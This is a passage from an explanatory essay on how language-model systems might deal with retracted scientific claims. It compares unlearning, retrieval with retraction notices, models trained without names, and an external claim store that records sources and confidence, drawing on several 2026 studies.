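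Even a method that removed a claim perfectly might be the wrong response to a retraction. Other evidence for the claim may still stand, like the independent report in the earlier numerical example, and a model that forgets the claim loses that evidence too. It also can't warn people about the retraction. If a patient asks about the compound, a useful answer would mention that a well-known trial reported a benefit and that the journal later retracted the paper. For plausible but discredited findings, it may be better to teach the model about the retraction than to make it forget the claim, though corrections have their own weaknesses.

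### Keeping documents outside the model

The company could instead leave the weights alone and have the model answer from a collection of documents. In this approach, called retrieval, software searches the collection for passages relevant to a question and copies them into the context. If a journal retracts an article, the company can delete it or attach the retraction notice, and the change takes effect with the next question. The company doesn't need to estimate which document a passage came from, because the software fetched it from the collection.

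The collection may still contain reviews that repeat the retracted finding. Some will cite the article, so a program could flag them for checking, but a textbook or news story may give no reference. Retrieval also uses more input tokens per question, about 130 times as many as citing from memory by Huang and colleagues' estimate. In their tests, retrieval gave better citations than memory when the search was good and worse ones when it was poor. Combining the two generally worked best.

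A more serious problem is that the model keeps what it learned in training. Khalifa and colleagues point out that a model given retrieved text is not guaranteed to rely on it, and Abbas and colleagues found that models often cite a passage for an answer that came from memory. If the company deletes the article and the search finds nothing else about the compound, the model may repeat the claim from its weights, leaving the doctor with no article to check. Keeping the article with its retraction notice is often safer than deleting it, because the retrieved text then includes the notice.

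In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) studied how memory and retrieval combine in nanochat, a family of small models with public training text. They searched that text for the answers to thousands of questions. On a set of Google search questions whose answers appeared in the text, the largest models answered about a quarter correctly from memory, and about half when they also saw a passage with the answer. Even with a suitable passage, the models were more accurate on questions whose answers had appeared in their training text.

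Gu and colleagues conclude that memory and retrieved text complement each other, though questions whose answers never appear in the training text may also be harder for other reasons. If memory does help a model use a sound passage, it could also help a discredited claim persist after the passage stating it is removed.

### Models trained to remember less

One response is to train a model with little factual knowledge of its own. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) replaced names in the training text with labels such as PERSON184. Each label stood for the same name throughout one document but not across documents, so the model could learn how sentences work without learning facts about particular people or places. When the model is used, software replaces the names in the question and the retrieved passages in the same way, then restores them in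 the answer.

The researchers trained matching pairs of models, one on ordinary text and one on text without names. In the pair with the most training text, the ordinary model correctly answered 27.5 per cent of a set of questions about Wikipedia articles from memory, and the model trained without names answered 1.9 per cent. When both had the relevant passage, the ordinary model got 49.8 per cent right and the model trained without names got 56.7 per cent, apparently because learning fewer facts had made it better at reading.

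For retractions, the more important result is that the model trained without names was less likely to answer when it lacked evidence. In a test where the models could choose whether to search Wikipedia, its rate of unsupported answers to a set of Google search questions was 13.2 per cent, compared with 21.5 per cent for the ordinary model. With retrieved passages, it also declined to answer more often (19 per cent compared with 11). A model like this would be less likely to repeat a claim after a company had withdrawn the only document that supported it.

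But the method might not remove the doctor's claim. The software looks for names of things such as people, places and events, so it may not recognise the chemical name of a drug. It also missed 10 to 13 per cent of the names it was meant to replace. A general statement, such as "two types of blood-pressure drug work better together", contains no names and would stay in the training text.

Replacing names could also hide useful information about sources. If the software gave *The Lancet* and a drug company similar labels, the model could not use their reputations to choose between them. It could still read a retraction notice, because the software would not replace a word like "retracted". Cohen and colleagues trained models with at most 3 billion weights on at most 20 billion tokens, far less text than leading models use. They also fine-tuned the models for each type of test, so it is uncertain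 whether the results would hold for a large general chatbot.

### A store of claims with their sources

Retrieval keeps track of documents, but a company using it also needs to know which claims rest on them. In *Truth for Believable AI*, Cochinescu (2026) built a store outside a model that records each claim the model makes. Each entry has a subject, an attribute and a value, such as a city, its country and "France", along with a confidence between 0 and 1. It also shows whether the claim came from the model's weights, a retrieved document, an inference or the user.

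These records affect how the system words an answer. It can state a claim from a document plainly if its confidence is at least 0.75, but it hedges any claim that it inferred or got from a user, regardless of confidence. If an answer comes from the model's weights and the confidence is below 0.4, the system declines to give it.

If a user disputes a claim in the store, the system accepts the correction only if its confidence in the old claim is below 0.75 or a retrieved document supports the new one. It logs the decision either way, and it can admit a mistake only if the log contains a matching change.

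Cochinescu tested this with a Qwen model with only half a billion weights and a set of 60 facts. The system accepted 44 per cent of true corrections to claims already in the store and 15 per cent of false ones. Every admission of error matched an entry in the log, as the design guaranteed. The system failed several tests that Cochinescu had set in advance, including one that checked whether recording the type of source improved its answers.

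Some of the trouble came from the confidence figures. When the system based them on the probabilities of the words in an answer, right answers tended to get lower confidence than wrong ones. Sampling several answers and checking whether they agreed worked better. The rule also has the known weakness that a user can overwrite any claim with a confidence below 0.75, even if a retrieved document contradicts the user.

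The store would not yet help with the doctor's article. It records that a claim came from a document but not which document, so no one could use a retraction notice to find the claims that depend on the article. The system also revises a claim only when it receives a different value, so it could respond to a rebutting defeater, such as a new trial with the opposite result, but not to a retraction, which supplies no new value.

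A store of claims could handle this if each entry listed the documents behind it and the system rechecked the entry whenever one of them was discredited. Truth maintenance systems did this in the 1970s for reasons that people had entered. For a claim from a retrieved document, software could record the document automatically. For a claim from the model's weights, the entry would have to rely on a citation or an attribution score, and both often point to the wrong document.
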